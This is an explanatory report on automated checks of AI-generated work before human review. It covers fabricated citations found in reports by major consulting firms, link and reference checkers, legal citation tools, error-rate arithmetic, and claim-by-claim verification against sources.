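# Automated checks on AI-generated work before human review, and how many errors they catch

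## What the checks look for and how their success is measured

Automated checking of AI-generated work means running programs or other AI models over it before a person reviews it and someone else relies on it. The work may be a consultant's report, a legal brief, a clinical note, a dataset or a piece of software. Each of these is a *deliverable*, a finished piece of work that someone will use. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write just as fluently when they lack the facts, and their work can contain invented sources, wrong figures, conclusions that do not follow, and gaps. A careful person can look for all of these by hand, but this is slow, so many organisations run automated checks first. The software marks passages that look wrong, and a human reviewer decides what to do about them.

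The value of automated checks before human review depends on how many errors get past both the software and the reviewer, and on how much time the reviewer spends on passages without errors. Measuring either requires deciding what counts as an error and what total to measure against.

### Four cases from consulting

In October 2025 the accounting and consulting firm KPMG published a report on customer experience and AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks). It took the report down in June 2026, after GPTZero, a company that makes detection tools, had checked its 45 citations in an investigation titled *Chasing the Hallucinations*. Five citations accurately identified a real source, 28 pointed towards a real source but got the title, author or date wrong, and 12 were too vague to trace. About half of the claims they were meant to support appeared false or misattributed. International Accounting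 Bulletin reported that, in answers to the Financial Times, the bank UBS called the passage about itself "factually incorrect", Swiss Federal Railways called its own "not accurate" and Transport for London called its own "misleading". KPMG replied that it takes the accuracy of its publications seriously and was reviewing how it had produced the report. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) notes that it is unconfirmed which AI system KPMG's staff used and how heavily they used it.

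In July, the next instalment of GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* covered four reports from PwC Middle East. One cited a journal article on electric cars and air quality in Riyadh that does not exist. Another put the number of public charging points in China at 13 million, but the International Energy Agency publication cited in its footnote gives 3.58 million. A third promoted a PwC framework, "Citizen Pulse", and named Denmark, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Australia as governments already using it, though none of the cited pages contains evidence of that. Constantin (2026), in *PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop*, noted that the web address in one footnote still contained a tag from ChatGPT. The Financial Times verified the findings. PwC told International Accounting Bulletin that it "is updating a limited number of supporting citations", which understates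 the problem, given the unsupported claim about the four governments.

Deloitte's case is older, and ordinary reporting uncovered it. The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador had paid nearly $1.6 million for a 526-page plan for its health workforce. In November 2025 The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* identified at least four citations in the plan to papers that do not, or appear not to, exist. The reporter had contacted people whom Deloitte listed as authors. Martha MacLeod, a retired professor of nursing, said her team never did the cost-effectiveness analysis the plan credited to it and never had the financial data for one. Deloitte told Fortune that it stood by its recommendations, that the corrections would not affect the findings, and that it had used AI only "to support a small number of research citations" (Paoli, 2025,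 *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*). The province's health department told VOCM, a local broadcaster, that the firm had promised to review every citation. A month earlier, Deloitte's Australian firm had agreed to refund part of its fee for a government report that cited nonexistent papers and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment. AB magazine later wrote that Deloitte had submitted amended reports in both countries.

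The most recent case, from November 2026, is also the most disputed. GPTZero flagged 15 of 89 citations in an agriculture paper that Accenture's African arm had produced with IE University in Spain, and another 16 in two research papers by Accenture staff that were not official company publications. Accenture's reported response covers only the agriculture paper. The firm said its review had found "human error" and "no evidence" of AI hallucinations, but declined to explain how it had reached that conclusion. It promised to correct and republish the paper. Despite its headline, Tech Times UK's *Accenture's AI Report Contained 31 Fake Citations* (2026) explains that GPTZero flagged the 31 citations under its own definition, which includes real publications cited with a wrong title, date or author.

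GPTZero, which exposed three of the four cases, sells the kind of tool that finds them, and its KPMG and PwC investigations both end by inviting readers to try its Hallucination Check. The findings still deserve attention, since the Financial Times confirmed many of them and UBS could judge claims about its own work without a detector. But GPTZero's commercial interest is a reason to trust the individual examples more than the totals, which depend on how a fake is defined. The four PwC reports contained many poor citations, but GPTZero counted only four as fake by its own standard. The cases also came from a search for suspicious reports, so they don't show how often consultants' reports in general contain such errors.

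### Kinds of fault

A *fault* is any error that would lead a competent client to send a deliverable back, such as a footnote that cites the wrong study. The client would send it back whether a model or an analyst made the error, so Accenture's answer about who made the errors hardly matters to the person checking the work. That person needs to know the type of error, because a check that is good at finding one type can be useless for another.

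The Riyadh article is an invented source, because the journal contains no article with that title by those authors. The KPMG report more often cited a real source that does not support the claim. For example, it said the Austrian electricity company Verbund runs AI agents that manage household appliances and car charging. The closest match for the footnote is a press release about Verbund's investment in a Swedish start-up, with no mention of agents, appliances or cars.

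These two types come apart more than one might expect. GPTZero assessed KPMG's citations twice, once for whether the source exists as described and once for whether it supports the text. It could match 33 citations to a source. Of those sources, 12 supported the claim, seven did so partly and 14 did not. Six of the 16 citations that GPTZero had classed as hallucinations, mostly for wrong titles and authors, nonetheless led to a source that backed the claim. And of the five accurate citations, only one fully backed it. The UBS passage had one of the five. A magazine article with the title KPMG gave really exists, but it describes nothing that an AI agent does. Software that only looked up references would have passed it. (How such software works, and what it makes of dead links, is the matter of "Checking that cited sources exist".)

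A false fact can also appear without a footnote. KPMG wrote that the airline Emirates has a mobile chatbot, Sara, that can change passengers' flights, but Sara is a robot and cannot change flights. Wrong numbers are false facts that a program can sometimes check by recalculating them or looking them up, as with the charging points. A less certain example is KPMG's statement, attributed to "KPMG research", that 55% of chief executives rank AI as their top investment priority. KPMG's own survey of chief executives from the same month gives 71% for what looks like the same question. GPTZero acknowledged that there may be an innocent explanation. The figures may come from different surveys or differently worded questions, but a reviewer would still want to ask about the discrepancy.

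In a faulty inference, every statement can be correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. PwC wrote that regions with Citizen Pulse systems had seen more reliable services and fewer complaints about utilities. GPTZero found no region that had adopted the framework, so the claim is already factually wrong. But even if services had improved after a region adopted it, they might have improved anyway, so the improvement would not show that the framework works.

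The same PwC report also contains an *omission*, which is something missing that should be there. It never defines Citizen Pulse. Omissions are difficult to check for because there is no sentence to mark, a problem covered in "AI reviewers that read the whole document for faults". The last type of error, failing code, does not appear in these four cases. Code can fail by crashing, which everyone notices, or by running smoothly and returning the wrong result.

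### Wrong about the world, or wrong about the source

People rightly use *hallucination* for both output that is false and output that is not supported by the material it should be based on. The two failures usually occur together, but either can occur alone.

One of PwC's reports cited a PwC survey of chief executives but footnoted a news article that doesn't mention the survey. The survey figure may be correct, since PwC ran the survey, but the footnote is still wrong. The reverse happened when GPTZero put questions to three AI tools and all three repeated false claims from PwC's report on charging networks. A *verifier* (a program or model that judges single claims, usually against evidence) would have accepted those answers if given the PwC report as evidence, because they matched it.

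Which test to apply depends on the job. Minutes of a meeting should match the recording even where a speaker got a date wrong, so an AI that silently corrects the date introduces an error. A market forecast has to be right about the market, even if a web page made the same mistake. Most verifiers compare a claim with supplied material, so they measure agreement with that material. A good score is evidence that the claims are true only if the material is reliable. No such comparison is possible when a cited paper does not exist, as happened in the Deloitte plan.

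### From draft to audit

Suppose a firm that uses automated checks has an AI system write a report on electric cars, and the draft contains PwC's sentence about 13 million charging points. The firm would handle that sentence roughly as follows.

1. Generation. The model searches the web, reads or skims some pages and writes the sentence, with a footnote to the International Energy Agency.
2. Automated checks. A program looks up the footnote. The publication exists, so the sentence passes. A verifier then compares the claim with the relevant page, finds 3.58 million and reports a conflict. An *AI reviewer*, a model that reads the whole deliverable and lists its faults, may or may not notice that 13 million sits oddly with other figures in the draft.
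3. Flags. The verifier's result becomes a *flag*, a mark on the sentence, ideally with the conflicting passage beside it so that the reviewer can see the reason.
4. Human review. The reviewer opens the source, agrees with the flag and corrects the figure, along with anything the draft derived from it. Or the reviewer, after forty flags that came to nothing, waves this one through. The reviewer also has to decide how much of the unflagged text to read closely.
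5. Release. The client gets the report, or it goes on the website.
6. Later audit. Someone goes back over the released text and looks for what everyone missed.

Automated checks, such as looking up a footnote, come before human review because they cost less than an expert's time. The expert should then see a draft with fewer errors. But checking in this order also affects what the expert looks at, and the expert can easily mistake an unflagged passage for a correct one.

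Many organisations skip the last step, which is the only one that reveals *escaped errors*, those still in the deliverable after all checks and review. Reviewers complain about false alarms, but missed errors go unnoticed unless someone looks for them. In all four consulting cases, outsiders did the audit, and they did it late. KPMG's report had been public for more than seven months when GPTZero published its findings. By then trade publications and a Czech newspaper had covered the report and spread some of its claims, and chatbots were citing it. Taking the report off the website did not remove the claims already repeated elsewhere.

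### Counting catches and false alarms

Four numbers describe how a check performs and the material it checks. In an invented example, a firm has a batch of reports containing 1,000 claims, where a *claim* is one statement that someone can check on its own. Fifty of the claims are wrong and 950 are right.

The *base rate* is the share of items that are wrong before any check: 50 in 1,000, or 5%.

*Recall* is the share of real errors that the check catches. If there are 50 wrong claims and recall is 60%, the check flags 30 of them and misses 20.

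The *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct items that the check wrongly flags. If the rate is 10% and 950 claims are correct, the reviewer also receives 95 false alarms.

*Precision* is the share of flags that mark real errors. Of the 125 flags, 30 mark real errors, so precision is 30/125, or 24%. A reviewer who follows up a flag finds nothing wrong about three times out of four.

Of the 875 claims the check did not flag, 20 are wrong. That is about 2.3%, compared with 5% of all the claims before the check. An unflagged claim is therefore somewhat more likely to be correct, but it still has not been verified.

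Now let the AI system improve until only five of the 1,000 claims are wrong, and leave the check exactly as it was. It catches three of the five. It also flags 10% of 995 correct claims, about 100 of them. Precision falls to 3%. Nobody has made the check worse, but the reviewer now opens more than thirty sources for every error found, and it would be natural to stop opening them. In general, with recall *r*, false-alarm rate *f* and base rate *b*:

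precision = *r* × *b* / (*r* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

When *b* is small, the correct claims are so numerous that even a low false-alarm rate swamps the real catches. Here is the same check again, on three batches of 1,000 claims:

| Wrong claims | True flags | False flags | Precision | Errors missed | Accuracy | Accuracy if it flagged nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 300 | 50 | 86% | 200 | 75% | 50% |
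| 50 | 30 | 95 | 24% | 20 | 88.5% | 95% |
| 5 | 3 | about 100 | 3% | 2 | 90% | 99.5% |

*Accuracy* in the last two columns is the share of all claims, right or wrong, that the check sorts correctly. On the two realistic batches, a check that never flags anything has higher accuracy than the working check, so accuracy is not a good way to judge checks on ordinary work.

Researchers often build test sets in which about half of the items are wrong, so that there are plenty of errors to count. When the split is even, accuracy is the average of recall and the share of correct items left alone, so very different checks can have the same accuracy. The check above scores 75%, as does a second one with 90% recall and a 40% false-alarm rate. On the batch with 50 wrong claims, the first raises 125 flags and misses 20 errors, while the second raises 425 flags and misses five. A bank and a marketing department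 might prefer different checks, but neither could choose between these two on accuracy alone.

Precision alone is also insufficient, because it doesn't give the false-alarm rate or the number of errors the check missed. Suppose a study finds that 80 of a check's 100 flags pointed to real errors. The other 20 were false alarms. If the test included 100 correct items, the false-alarm rate is 20%; if it included 10,000, the rate is 0.2%. Working out the false-alarm rate requires either the number of correct items in the test, or precision combined with recall and the base rate.

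GPTZero states that its Hallucination Check catches 99 of 100 flawed citations, a recall of 99%. It says the false positive rate "is higher" than the miss rate because the tool flags any citation it cannot verify online, but it gives no figure. The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on that figure. Raconteur cites a study that found 2% of citations in papers on the Social Science Research Network, an online repository, to be hallucinated. At that rate, 1,000 citations would include 20 bad ones, and the tool would catch nearly all of them. If it also flagged 1% of the good citations, it would raise about ten false alarms, and two flags in three would be right. If it flagged 10% of them, it would raise 98 false alarms, and about one flag in six would be right. GPTZero also advertises the tool as "more than 99% accurate" (Fortune, 2026), but a tool that flagged nothing would be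 98% accurate on the same repository.

Base rates depend on what one counts. Raconteur also reports a study in The Lancet that found fabricated references in 56.9 of every 10,000 biomedical papers. That is about 0.6% of papers, and it should not be compared with the 2% because each paper has many citations. Base rates are even harder to establish for consulting reports. GPTZero did not try to verify every claim even in the KPMG report, and the closest anyone has come to a base rate for that report is "around half".

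Measuring recall also requires a complete count of the errors, including the ones the check missed. For *natural errors*, those the AI made unprompted, someone has to go through every item by hand. It takes less work to insert *planted errors* and see how many the check flags. The count is then exact, but the result holds only for planted errors. GPTZero thinks that PwC's 13 million came from a misreading of a web page, where that figure was the number of electric cars sold in China. A tester who changes figures at random will seldom produce an error like that, in which the number is real and comes from the right publisher on the right subject. A check that catches the random errors may well miss it.

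## Checking that cited sources exist

The easiest check on a draft is to look up whether its sources exist. A program can do this without understanding the draft, since an address usually opens or fails and a catalogue either lists a title or doesn't. But a failed lookup is weaker evidence than it seems, because real pages sometimes fail to open for a program and catalogues have gaps.

### Web links

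A link check runs in five steps.

1. The program extracts the addresses, typically by searching the text for anything that begins with "http://" or "https://".
2. It requests each page. A "HEAD" request brings back only the server's description of the page, which saves time. If the server rejects that kind of request, the program requests the whole page.
3. It reads the status code, a three-digit number in the server's reply. The code 200 means the page is there, 404 that the server has no such page, 403 that it refuses access, and 429 that it has received too many requests.
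4. After a 404, the program looks for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages.
5. It labels the link. A page that opens is live. A 404 with an archived copy is dead, meaning that the page once existed. A 404 without a copy is probably invented. Everything else is unknown.

These are the rules of urlhealth, an 83-line program released with *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026). The paper also surveys how often AI systems cite bad links. The survey used a slightly broader rule, which counted almost any error except a 403 as a link that does not open.

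The survey tested ten systems on one set of research questions. Two were "deep research" agents from Google and OpenAI, which search in many steps and write long reports. The other eight were models with web search: Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 with their "mini" versions, and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Depending on the system, 3% to 13% of links were invented and 5% to 18% did not open. Google's agent had the highest rate of both. The paper gives a total of 53,090 links, but its counts for the ten systems add up to 23,269. On a second set of questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 produced another 168,021 links, of which 8.2% did not open. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the rates may not hold for current systems.

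About two thirds of the failed links from OpenAI's agent had an archived copy, so the agent had probably found real pages through an outdated search index. None of the failed links from the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models had an archived copy. A reviewer can often repair a dead link by citing the archived copy, but an invented link leaves the claim without a source.

Rao and colleagues then gave three models the urlhealth tool to test their own links and replace bad ones before answering. The share of links that did not open fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A weaker model, GPT-5-nano, called the tool but kept proposing links that had already been flagged. After as many as 14 rounds, 7.5% of its links were still bad.

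The figures below 1% exclude the unknown links, which made up 10% of Gemini's total and about 20% for the other two. To classify such links, the researchers opened 600 from answers written without the tool, using an automated browser that behaves like a person's. Of these, 32% were live, 57% led to a working site that blocked access with a paywall or a barrier against bots, and 11% were dead. If the same proportions held for the corrected answers, dead links among the unknowns would add between 1.4 and 2.2 percentage points, more than the confirmed failures.

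The reason a link was labeled "unknown" helps indicate whether the page is dead. Academic publishers such as ScienceDirect often send a 403 error to any program, and only about one in 383 of those pages was dead. Reddit also limits automated requests, and 18% of GPT-5.1's links went to Reddit. But nearly half of the pages were dead when the program could not connect, so a reviewer with a long list of unknowns should check those links first.

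Gaps in the archive also cause false alarms. A real page that vanished before the Wayback Machine saved it gets the label "probably invented". The researchers describe their rates of invention as lower bounds, but this error raises the rates. Their audit covered only unknown links, so it doesn't show how often the label "probably invented" is wrong.

The check also misses invented sources whose links work. One paper at a 2025 conference cited a nonexistent article on AI for language learning, with a link that opened a real but unrelated paper. A link checker would have marked the link as live. Catching the error requires comparing the details in the reference with those of the linked work.

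### Papers and books

To check a reference to a paper or book, a program splits it into title, authors, year, journal or publisher, and DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) if there is one. It then searches databases such as Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar for the closest record and scores the match. In the checker that *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes, the title supplies 60% of the score, the authors 25% and the journal 15%. A reference with a real title, the right journal and entirely made-up authors would therefore score 75 out of 100, and the checker would flag it only if the cut-off were higher than that.

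Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, ran a simpler version over every paper from three series of language-technology conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) in 2024 and 2025. That came to 17,842 papers with 741,656 references. They narrowed the search to references that mention these conferences or the preprint repository arXiv, and compared titles with this formula:

similarity = 1 − (character edits needed to turn one title into the other) / (length of the longer title)

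If no title in the databases reached a similarity of 0.9, the reference went onto a list for checking by hand. A 60-character title can contain six wrong characters and still pass. Titles with most typing errors therefore pass, but so does an invented title that differs from a real one by one short word.

The program flagged 4,104 references in 2,950 papers. The researchers confirmed an invented reference in 295 of those papers, or one in ten. They found one in 5% of papers with one flag and 77% of papers with four or more. Sakai and colleagues therefore recommend a closer look at papers with three or four flags. However, a cut-off of four flags would have caught only 59 of the 295 papers, since two thirds of them had just one or two. The program's recall is unknown because nobody checked the references it passed. Even so, the number of papers with a confirmed invented reference rose from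 20 in 2024 to 275 in 2025, too steep a rise for noise in the method to explain.

Many false alarms occur because software misreads a reference list in a PDF before the search begins. Others come from real sources that academic databases don't cover, such as web pages. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), a survey of several large paper collections, treated the share of references that went unmatched before chatbots arrived as the method's error rate, and counted only the excess since then as invented. A firm could do something similar by running a checker over reports its staff wrote before 2022, where nearly every source flagged as invented would be a false alarm.

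Two studies measured both recall and false alarms. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, built a test of 2,526 references to machine-learning papers, in which most of the bad references were altered versions of real ones. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, ran five free checkers on 104 references they had verified by hand, 33 of which were faulty. The last column of the table shows precision, calculated with the formula from the previous section, for a batch in which 2% of references are bad. Kim and colleagues consider that rate realistic for a conference.

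| Check | Tested by | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision at a 2% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup alone | Kim and colleagues | 22% | 4% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, from memory | Kim and colleagues | 92% | 16% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with lookups | Kim and colleagues | 99% | 43% | 4% |
| bibtex-updater (fixed rules) | Kim and colleagues | 82% | 5% | 25% |
| bibtex-updater, then Sonnet 4.6 | Kim and colleagues | 99% | 4% | 35% |
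| RefChecker | Badalova and Mayr | 97% | 51% | 4% |
| CheckIfExist | Badalova and Mayr | 94% | 48% | 4% |
| Hallucinator | Badalova and Mayr | 88% | 39% | 4% |
| HalRef | Badalova and Mayr | 73% | 75% | 2% |
| HalluCiteChecker | Badalova and Mayr | 55% | 28% | 4% |

Access to databases more than doubled Sonnet's false-alarm rate. The model tended to flag a reference as soon as one lookup found nothing, but every database has gaps, and real papers are often missing from one of them. The better policy is to flag a reference only when several databases lack it or a record contradicts it, and to send the rest to a person.

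In the combined check in the fifth row, a program with fixed rules settles the references it can and sends only the uncertain ones to a language model, which may make up to five lookups for each. The result is the best in the table, but the researchers developed bibtex-updater alongside the test and treat its scores as an upper bound. The 2% base rate is also too high for some collections. Badalova and Mayr cite an estimate of 0.39% for arXiv in 2025, and at that rate only about one in ten of the combined check's flags would be right.

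Models that judge references from memory are also less reliable on recent papers. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of real papers from 2021 to 2023 and 76% of those from 2024 and 2025, many of which it had never seen in training. Kim and colleagues found that the hardest errors for almost every model to detect were titles with one or two changed words and swapped authors.

The second study is small, and 26 of its 33 faulty references come from one document. In that study, HalRef flagged good references slightly more often than bad ones, so its flags did not help identify the bad ones, though HalRef is designed for PDFs in one conference's format. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) designed *HalluCiteChecker* to run offline on a laptop in seconds, and it searches only three local databases.

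Results on made-up errors may also overstate how well a checker works. *CiteAudit* (2026) tested checkers on references its researchers generated and on errors from real papers. According to Rao and colleagues, GPT-5.2's F1 score, which combines recall and precision, fell from 96% on the generated references to 33% on the errors from real papers.

All these rates depend on how a study separates typing errors from invented references. Sakai and colleagues count a reference as invented if no such paper turns up, or if the closest match differs in at least two key details, such as title and authors. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education research, used a stricter standard. It counted a reference only if it contained provably fabricated details and repeated searches by hand found no such publication, so a missing author or venue was not enough. When Kim and colleagues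 stopped counting real works with wrong details as hallucinations, bibtex-updater alone did better than the combined check. The definition matters a great deal when a flag can lead to an accusation. Someone reviewing a client report can mostly ignore it, since a wrong year needs correcting whoever introduced it.

### Conferences that screen submissions

ICLR, a machine-learning conference, ran an automated reference check on its 19,525 submissions for 2026. The program searched for each reference in several databases and on the web. *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* (ICLR, 2026) acknowledges "a significant false positive rate" but gives no figure. For example, the program flagged a real paper whose non-English title the citing authors had translated. Area chairs, the senior reviewers, therefore examined the flags first, and the programme chairs then checked them all again.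 At least three people looked at every flagged submission. The conference rejected submissions with confirmed fabricated references without further review and let authors appeal.

ACL 2026 checked references after accepting papers. An automated system flagged references in the final versions, and human experts confirmed that more than 100 papers cited work that does not exist. The conference withdrew its acceptance of all these papers, and ACL later ruled that they must go through normal resubmission. Peer reviewers had missed the nonexistent references. The statement does not give the number of false flags.

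For EMNLP 2026, GPTZero announced that its detector would check every entry in every bibliography and that senior members of the programme committee would verify the flags. A paper with "any unverifiable reference" risked rejection, and its authors risked a ban on submitting to that year's conference and the next. "Unverifiable" covers more than invented references, because an obscure but real report can be impossible to find online, so much depends on how thoroughly the committee searches.

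### Court filings

Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that courts worldwide have issued more than 2,000 decisions involving material fabricated by AI. An American case citation gives the place where the case is published. For example, "276 F.3d 659" is the case that begins on page 659 of volume 276 of the Federal Reporter's third series. A lookup can establish whether there is a case at that location and whether it is the one named. CourtListener, a free database, offers a service that compares citations with more than 18 million on file and flags those it cannot find.

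Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested how well models with access to CourtListener and the web can check legal citations. They planted errors in extracts from appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before chatbots, and added 300 statements about cases that earlier models had written. Across all types of error, including misquotations, GPT-5 caught 84% of the errors, but only 41% of its flags were correct. The coding agent Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, caught 63% of the errors, and 76% of its flags were correct. Every system except the one using the smallest model found more than 80% of the nonexistent cases and mismatched names. Wrong page numbers were much harder to catch. GPT-5 found only 53% of them, partly because free databases often lack the printed page numbers.

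Gaps in the database also caused false alarms in this test, which included 132 correct citations that could not be found in CourtListener. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as hallucinated, while GPT-5, which more often searched elsewhere, flagged 25%. The checks also found more than ten old mistakes by human lawyers. One brief cited *Vela v. City of Houston* as "216 F.3d 659" when the volume is 276. A program that checks only the volume and page number would report the case as missing, whereas a search by name would find it and reveal the wrong digit.

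In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, the same researchers propose that courts screen documents at or before filing. The US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit instead now requires human review of every filing that uses AI, as Henderson (2026) reports in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*. A growing number of tools can help with that review, including one presented in Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026), which takes about eight minutes per document. The team tried it on 26 filings known to contain false citations, but the announcement gives neither recall nor a false-alarm rate.

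Finding a case in a database shows only that it exists. Hicks warns that CourtListener's lookup does not check whether a case supports the point it is cited for. Similarly, a reference checker would have passed the magazine article that KPMG cited for its claim about UBS, because the article was real. Liu and colleagues give an example from a Pennsylvania defamation suit, in which a lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin*, a real decision, for the rule that a plaintiff must show exactly which words were defamatory. The decision contains nothing about identifying the words in a complaint, and only someone who read it would know that.

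## Checking each claim against its source

Reading *Blackwell v. Eskin* would have exposed its misuse, and software can do a version of that reading. It takes one statement from a draft, finds the relevant passages in the source and judges whether they support the statement. This claim check can catch false claims that a lookup passes because their sources are real, but it can go wrong in more ways because every step requires judgement.

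The idea of checking each claim against its source comes from two methods for grading language models, as Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid recount in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026). FActScore, which Min and colleagues published in 2023, split AI-written biographies into statements of one fact each and scored each biography by the share of its statements that Wikipedia supported. SAFE followed in 2024 and used web search to check long answers on many subjects.

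Most later systems follow the same steps. A language model splits the text into claims, and a search finds the passages most relevant to each one. Another model, the judge, compares each claim with its passages and labels it supported, contradicted or undecidable. The program then flags the doubtful claims for a person or has a model rewrite them.

### A wrong date in a report on Amazon

In *Deep FinResearch Bench*, Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2026) had four research agents write investment reports on large American companies, then checked the reports' claims against the pages they cited. One report claimed that the UK competition regulator accepted Amazon's commitments and closed its inquiry into the company's marketplace in February 2024, citing the regulator's own page on the inquiry.

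A splitter might turn the sentence into three claims: the regulator accepted commitments from Amazon, it closed the investigation, and it did both in February 2024. The search should then bring up the timetable on the cited page, where the entry for 3 November records that the regulator published its decision on the commitments and closed the investigation. The judge marks the first two claims as supported and the date as contradicted. The program then flags the date and shows the timetable entry beside it, so a reviewer can settle the matter in seconds.

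The check could also have failed at any of these steps. If the splitter drops the date, the rest of the claim is true and passes. If the search returns the page's introduction instead of the timetable, the judge has nothing to compare the date with. The judge could also mark the whole sentence as supported because the page mentions commitments and a closed investigation, without checking the date.

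A claim is undecidable when the cited source neither supports nor contradicts it, and the reviewer handles it differently from a contradicted claim. For example, another report put Amazon's shares outstanding at about 10.6 billion. Other evidence supports the number, but the article in the footnote never mentions it. Haque and colleagues count this as a hallucination, but the reviewer can keep the figure and needs only a better footnote. A flag is more useful if it shows whether the source contradicts the claim or doesn't address it.

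### Splitting a sentence without losing its conditions

Checkers split sentences into separate claims because a sentence can be partly right. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a recurring failure in which a statement with several parts was not split, and the verifier accepted all of it on evidence for one part.

Splitting too finely causes the opposite problem, because it separates claims from their qualifiers. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." RefChecker, a tool that reduces text to subject, relation and object, splits this into separate claims about the population, the year and the exclusion. The first claim is only that France has a population of 64.5 million. A source that counts the overseas departments will give a higher number,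 so the judge may reject the claim even though it was correct in the original sentence. The split can also hide an error, because if the writer had put the wrong year, the population claim could still match a source from another year.

Another tool, VeriScore, keeps the date and the exclusion inside one claim, so a single wrong detail makes the entire claim false and the reviewer has to work out which detail it was. TriQua attaches the conditions to the main claim as labelled parts and has the judge mark the part that is wrong, which saves the reviewer time. In a test on 157 biographies, TriQua's scores differed from those of human annotators by 8.2 percentage points on average, slightly less than the 8.5 for RefChecker and 9.0 for VeriScore.

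The splitter is a language model, so it can change what it splits. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) examines cases where the model replaces a statement in the text with something it learned in training. In the Amazon example, a splitter that had learned the right month could write "November" into the claim, and the judge would then approve a date that the report doesn't contain. These replacements occurred mainly when the instructions allowed the model to correct mistakes. Under neutral instructions, they affected only 0.2% to 0.5% of claims. It is therefore safer to instruct the splitter to copy errors unchanged.

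Splitting text into claims mostly works when the text is simple. Two researchers checked 410 claims by hand for *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026). One claim misstated the original text, and another 13 made no sense without the surrounding sentences, typically because of an unclear "he" or "it". This is a problem because the search in the next step uses only the claim. Studies disagree on whether splitting improves the final verdict. One plausible reason, given in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), is that splitting may help only when the search finds evidence for each part separately and the verdicts on the parts are reliable.

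### Finding the passage that decides the question

Sources are often too long to show the judge in full for every claim, so the program splits them into passages, ranks these by relevance to the claim, and gives the judge only the top few. One method ranks passages by the words they share with the claim. Another converts the claim and each passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and ranks passages by how close their lists are to the claim's. Many systems combine the two.

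A passage needed to verify a claim may look irrelevant to both kinds of search. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) use the made-up claim that the founder of a company called Acme was born in France. Verifying it takes three passages: Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is a city in France. The passage about Alder shares only the country's name with the claim, so a search for the claim would probably rank it below many other passages about France. If the search misses it, the judge has to answer "undecidable" or guess.

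To measure the effect, the researchers checked 293 claims twice with the same small model. They first gave it a tiny collection that held little besides the right evidence, and a single search found everything needed for 226 of the 228 claims that had evidence. When they switched to the full collections, which for Wikipedia meant about 20 million passages, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points. Letting the model ask follow-up questions and search again multiplied the number of model calls but did not recover the lost accuracy.

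The system sometimes reported too little evidence even when it had the right passage. In the easy condition, it gave that answer for 34 claims that it should have decided, and the judge had all the evidence for 33 of them. Of those 33, the judge declined to decide 15, and the program's consistency rules overturned a firm verdict on the other 18. For one claim about Labor Day, the judge reasoned correctly that the evidence refuted the claim but then entered "supported" as its verdict. Because no passage supported the claim, a rule changed the verdict to "not enough information". When a reviewer sees that verdict, the source may still contain enough evidence to decide the claim.

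The model in that study has only nine billion parameters, and stronger models make better use of what they find. *VELD-QA* (2026) tests question answering over long documents, which involves the same search. When the search returned every page they needed, several Claude models and GPT-6 Astra scored only 1.9 to 4.2 points lower than when the testers gave them the right pages directly. When the search missed a page, they scored 35 to 39 points lower. Two older models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, lost 25.9 and 19.9 points even with every page present, and in 87% of these errors the model cited the right page but took the wrong value from it.

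*PROBE* (Zhang, Belcak and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by testing each stage. Its 12,000 test cases cover summaries, answers to questions and texts rewritten in another style. It scores models separately on four steps: splitting the text, finding evidence, evaluating it and locating the hallucination. Models struggled mainly with finding evidence, and training on examples of that step substantially improved their performance on it. All the models did considerably better when they worked through the steps than when they were asked in a single prompt whether the text contained a hallucination.

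Even when a search finds a passage that supports a claim, a condition elsewhere in the document may overturn it, as when a contract grants a right on page 3 and withdraws it on page 40. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) calls this an "undercutter" and acknowledges that its method doesn't solve the problem. Reading more of the document is a partial remedy. The system in *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) checks each claim against overlapping passages, then against the whole text, using the first result as a guide. This takes more computation and requires the judge to handle a long document.

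### Small trained judges and large prompted ones

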